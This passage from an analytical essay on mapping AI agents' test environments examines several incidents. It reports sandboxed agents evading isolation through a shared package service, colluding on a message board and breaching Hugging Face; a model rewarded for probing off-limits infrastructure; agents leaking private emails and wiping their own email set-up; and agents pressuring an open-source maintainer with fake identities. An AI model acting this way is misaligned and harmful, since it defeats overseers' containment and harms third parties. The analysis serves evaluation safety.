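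Aonzo and colleagues also advise running the same tasks in several versions of the harness and reporting the worst result. This should catch some agents that behave well only when they recognise a particular set-up, but it needs enough trials. If an agent misbehaves 10% of the time in all five versions of a harness, and the evaluator runs 20 trials in each, the worst version will show a rate of about 18% on average, purely by chance. The evaluator should therefore repeat the worst version with fresh trials before reporting its rate.

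If the evaluator has an agent map its own sandbox and then tests it in the same session, the agent will start the test with clues that it is being evaluated. The evaluator should use a separate copy of the agent for the mapping and make sure the tested agent can't read that copy's notes.

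## Case reports: access that evaluators had not accounted for

In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, agents in separate sandboxes could read each other's notes. OpenAI had meant to keep the runs apart but had connected them to the same software service. The published accounts are unusually detailed, so readers can check which steps of the incident a map would have shown.

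### From a shared service to Hugging Face

Programmers usually build on packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. An agent that could download packages directly from the internet would not be isolated, so OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied them. Many sandboxes logged in to the service with the same credential.

The agents could also save files on the service. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not get, so it left a note asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board. OpenAI notes that this took no exploit, because the agents used the credential they had. In the following weeks agents also found previously unknown flaws that gave a route to the internet.

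| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that is using the service as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
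| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has had a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI establishes that its own agents were probably responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody handling that inquiry evidently yet suspected a route from OpenAI's sandboxes to Hugging Face.

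METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for this inquiry. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. They could ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the main model involved. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own investigation. So OpenAI supplied almost all the evidence on the points that matter most for mapping,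 such as how the service was configured and who knew about the messages in May and June.

### What a map would have shown

Someone mapping this environment in April would have had the configuration to read and could have tried things out. That would have been enough for some links in the chain but not for others:

| Link in the chain | Could a mapper have recorded it beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Many sandboxes used one service and one credential | Yes, from the configuration |
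| An agent could write to the service | Yes, from its permissions or by saving a file |
| One agent could read what another had written | Yes, by trying it from two sandboxes |
| The service could fetch things from outside | Yes, from the configuration |
| Flaws in the service let agents use its outside connection | No |
| Working Hugging Face credentials were exposed on the public internet | Not from OpenAI's systems |
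| Hugging Face's own systems had flaws | No |

The first three links form a route from one agent to another. A tester could have confirmed the route without using a model, by having a script in one sandbox save a file and a script in a second sandbox look for it. That would have taken minutes. According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April, almost three months before the break-in.

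The fourth link creates a possible route from an agent through the service to the internet. The map would have shown that the sandbox's isolation depended on one complicated piece of software having no flaws that opened this route. It could not have shown that the route was open, because nobody knew about the flaws. An evaluator who saw this dependence could have stocked the service with packages in advance and cut its outside connection during the tests, though this would have been less convenient. OpenAI similarly concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services with indirect paths out. It has since removed the package service from that research environment.

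OpenAI's engineers knew that the service existed, because they had installed it to reduce direct contact with the internet. They seem to have missed that it could also carry messages between agents. An inventory that listed it as "package service, for installing software" would have been accurate but would not have revealed this use. To find it, the mapper would have had to consider every action that the service made possible, as Stix and colleagues advise.

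The rebuild in July illustrates how hard that is, even for people who have just been warned. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked known vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make, but agents were leaving messages again within two days. According to METR, they needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Listing package installation as read-only would have repeated the analyst's mistake of assuming that the office agent's web reader could only read.

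Checking the rebuilt service once might not have helped either. Three early attempts to contact outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but an attempt on 8 July succeeded. A tester who stopped after the failures would have marked the route as closed.

The agents also changed their environment. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. No map drawn before the tests could have included these changes. With agents this persistent, someone has to update the map during testing, which favours the version of the proposal that allows revisions over one that finishes the map first.

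The message board also made the evaluation's results harder to interpret. ExploitGym is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a vulnerability by itself. Once agents share discoveries, one agent's success may be partly due to another's work, and the runs are no longer independent trials. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the other agents were an affordance that nobody had listed, so each agent's contextual capabilities were greater than its evaluators thought.

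### Causes that a map would have left in place

OpenAI reviewed ExploitGym's 898 tasks and found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% figure counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks (198 ÷ 0.93), including at most 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

This is strong evidence that hopeless or near-hopeless tasks drove the agents to look for other ways to score. It also suggests that evaluators could address the problem without changing the agents' access, by dropping those tasks. But an unsolved task may just be very hard, and evaluators need very hard tasks to find a new model's upper limit. They would have to separate the impossible tasks from the difficult ones, perhaps by having a human expert attempt a sample.

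Mapping would have helped with the first messages in May, though probably not with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks in July. One of the May tasks depended on the missing database file, and another on online documents that the agent was blocked from opening. Comparing what each task needed with what its sandbox contained would have exposed both problems.

Training also played a part. OpenAI found that the main model probed out-of-bounds infrastructure increasingly often during one of its training runs, and that this probing sometimes earned a reward. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. A list of tools and permissions would not have included these tendencies. OpenAI's later test used a product's harness and instructions, which greatly reduced the behaviour without closing any route.

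By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. This was in effect the entry missing from the map, but the run continued. Better mapping might therefore not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI's staff already had the information and did not act on it.

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what it meant. If responders had been required to update a shared map, and someone had to approve that map before tests resumed on 7 July, news of the board might have reached someone with the authority to keep them paused. That is plausible, but it supports a rule about who must read the map, and a similar rule about alerts could have had the same effect. OpenAI also believes that its newer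 monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An alert alone had not been enough in June, though OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

A map that someone had checked would probably have prevented or exposed the message board. It is much less clear that it would have prevented the break-in, because the flaws that gave access to the internet were in the service, and a single agent working alone might still have found one.

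### Zero Energy: a score with an unplanned head start

An unnoticed connection can also change what a score means without harming anyone. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, a simulated network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also broke in on every run it completed (11, according to Constantin).

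The models were supposed to start outside the network, break into its outward-facing machines, and work inwards to the research division. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without breaking into those machines first. AISI had not planted any weaknesses on purpose.

The test was meant to measure *f* × *q*, where *f* is the chance of getting past the outer machines and *q* is the chance of completing the attack from there. With the first stage optional, 12 successes out of 12 show with 95% confidence that *q* is at least 78%, but they provide almost no evidence about *f*. If *f* is 1, the score on the network as designed would be between 78% and 100%. If *f* is 0.5, it would be between 39% and 50%.

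*f* is probably not small, since the same models did original research to get through hardened services deeper in the network, but it has not been measured. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but those figures may also leave out some or all of the work of getting past the outer machines.

For many purposes *q* is the more important number. An attacker who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious attachment already has a foothold, and a defender would want to know what a model could do from there. The result still supports the claim that these models, with their safeguards off, can take over a hardened network from a favourable starting point, but not the stronger claim that they can do so from outside.

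The error has the opposite effect on failures. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If it had the same shortcut available, its failure is slightly more reassuring than a failure on the intended network, because the problem was easier. How much more reassuring depends on whether it ever noticed the shortcut. The models can still be compared with each other as long as they all faced the same router.

AISI lists several other conditions that made the attack easier. No human defenders responded, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Readers can allow for these conditions because AISI knew about them and reported them, but they could not have allowed for the router if AISI had not discovered and disclosed the error.

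Expert review of the design did not catch the error, because the design was presumably right and the router did not match it. A map copied from the design would have shown the intended boundary rather than the actual one. Finding the error required checking the map against the running system, in this case by trying to contact each protected service from the models' starting machine.

Zero Energy offers little support for insisting on a map before any test, because the mistake is cheap to repair. AISI can fix the router and run the test again, and at the median cost, another 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would use about $2,000 of model time. OpenAI, by contrast, could not undo what happened in July by running its test again. The case for requiring a map first is therefore much stronger where an unnoticed connection could lead to other people's systems than where it leads only to another part of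 the simulation.

### Agents of Chaos: probing without a list of routes

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had already shown how much people can find by trying things. The study gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to them, some in a friendly way and some trying to break them.

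The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner invented an urgent deadline and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned a file of 124 records, and then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out a social security number found in an email, but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. In a third case, an agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. It wiped its own email set-up instead, which left the email on the provider's server.

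Shapira and colleagues partly mapped their agents before testing them. They had built the agents, so they knew the tools, accounts, memory files and permissions, and they describe all of these, which covers a good part of the inventory. But they went from configuration to open-ended exploration without first listing routes or threats, and they asked participants to be creative. Some participants then did their own reconnaissance by getting the agents to list files and run simple commands.

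The study is therefore fair evidence that testers can find serious failures without a list of routes. It isn't evidence against the weaker claim that an inventory helps them, because the people running the study had one. It also can't show how efficient the probing was, because participation was voluntary, so it is unclear how many hours the ten breaches took, and no second group of twenty worked from a map for comparison.

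Tracing data from source to action would have predicted the email leaks. Strangers could write to the agents, and the agents could read private email and reply, which is the same combination that produced the office agent's routes. An analyst who had the configuration might have written a test for these leaks at the start. Tracing would not have predicted the wiped email account, because no private data left the system and the damage came from an agent choosing an absurdly drastic way to do what someone had asked. STPA might have predicted it if the analyst had asked what happens when an agent has to delete something and lacks the tool.

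So each approach would probably have found some things that the other missed, as the any-order version predicts. I would not put much weight on this, since it is easy to claim, after reading about a failure, that a method would have found it.

These results apply only partly to dangerous capabilities. The researchers wanted to show that failures exist, which takes only one example, but an evaluator would need more than that to show that an agent can't do something. In one of the study's unsuccessful attempts, the agent refused a request for help with faking an email's sender. In a study of vulnerabilities, that refusal counts in the agent's favour, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would have to treat it as inconclusive, because it doesn't show whether the agent could have helped.

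### Hindsight, selection and the missing comparison

Readers of OpenAI's chronology know from the start that the package service will matter. In April it would have been one entry on a map that also listed the browser, the web cache, the cloud hosts and the private network links. A mapper might have flagged half of those as worrying, and OpenAI could not have shut them all down and still run its tests. OpenAI makes its remark about missed early signals "with the benefit of hindsight".

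The best protection against hindsight is to give more weight to what people demonstrably knew at the time. The alert of 27 June meets this standard because responders made the connection to the message board before anyone knew the outcome. The claim that a mapper would have spotted the shared credential in April is weaker. What the configuration contained is reasonably well established, but what a person would have made of it is a guess.

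Selection bias is a separate problem, because incident reports cover only the tests that went wrong. Suppose that 90 in every 100 test environments contain an unmapped shared service, and that such services have no effect on the risk of an incident. About 90 in every 100 incident reports would still feature an unmapped service, and a reader could easily conclude that these services cause incidents. To find out whether they do, we would need to know how common they are in tests that went well, and evaluators seldom publish anything about the infrastructure of those tests.

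Selection can also hide the benefits of mapping, because nobody writes a case report about an incident that was prevented. Engineers and security staff at AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. Perhaps one of these would have led to an incident.

The closest available comparison is AISI's own incident, from the same month as OpenAI's. In AISI's case, the evaluators had deliberately given the agents internet access. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that some agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions,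 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

An accurate map of AISI's test would have listed internet access, but that would not have prevented the incident. A column for permissions might have helped more, by showing that prohibitions were missing. According to Pinsent Masons, the institute had not specified what the agents were prohibited from doing online. It is uncertain whether specifying this would have restrained the agents, because a written prohibition only works on a model that tends to follow it.

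Two incidents are far too few to compare rates, and they differ in much more than whether the access was known. But they do rule out the idea that only unknown access causes accidents.

Single cases are better suited to refuting general claims. OpenAI's incident shows that an agent without direct internet access can still get online, and Zero Energy shows that an expertly reviewed test environment can differ from its design. Cases also suggest what to check for. CyberScoop reports that in one outside test GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. That report and OpenAI's message board are good reasons for any map to include what earlier or parallel runs may have left within the agent's reach.

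Evaluators could make the next case report more informative with little effort by saving a dated copy of their map before each run and keeping it even if nothing goes wrong. After an incident, an investigator could then check whether the route the agent used was on the map, whether someone had noticed it and judged it safe, or whether it was missing. The maps from uneventful runs would show how often the same gaps do no harm.
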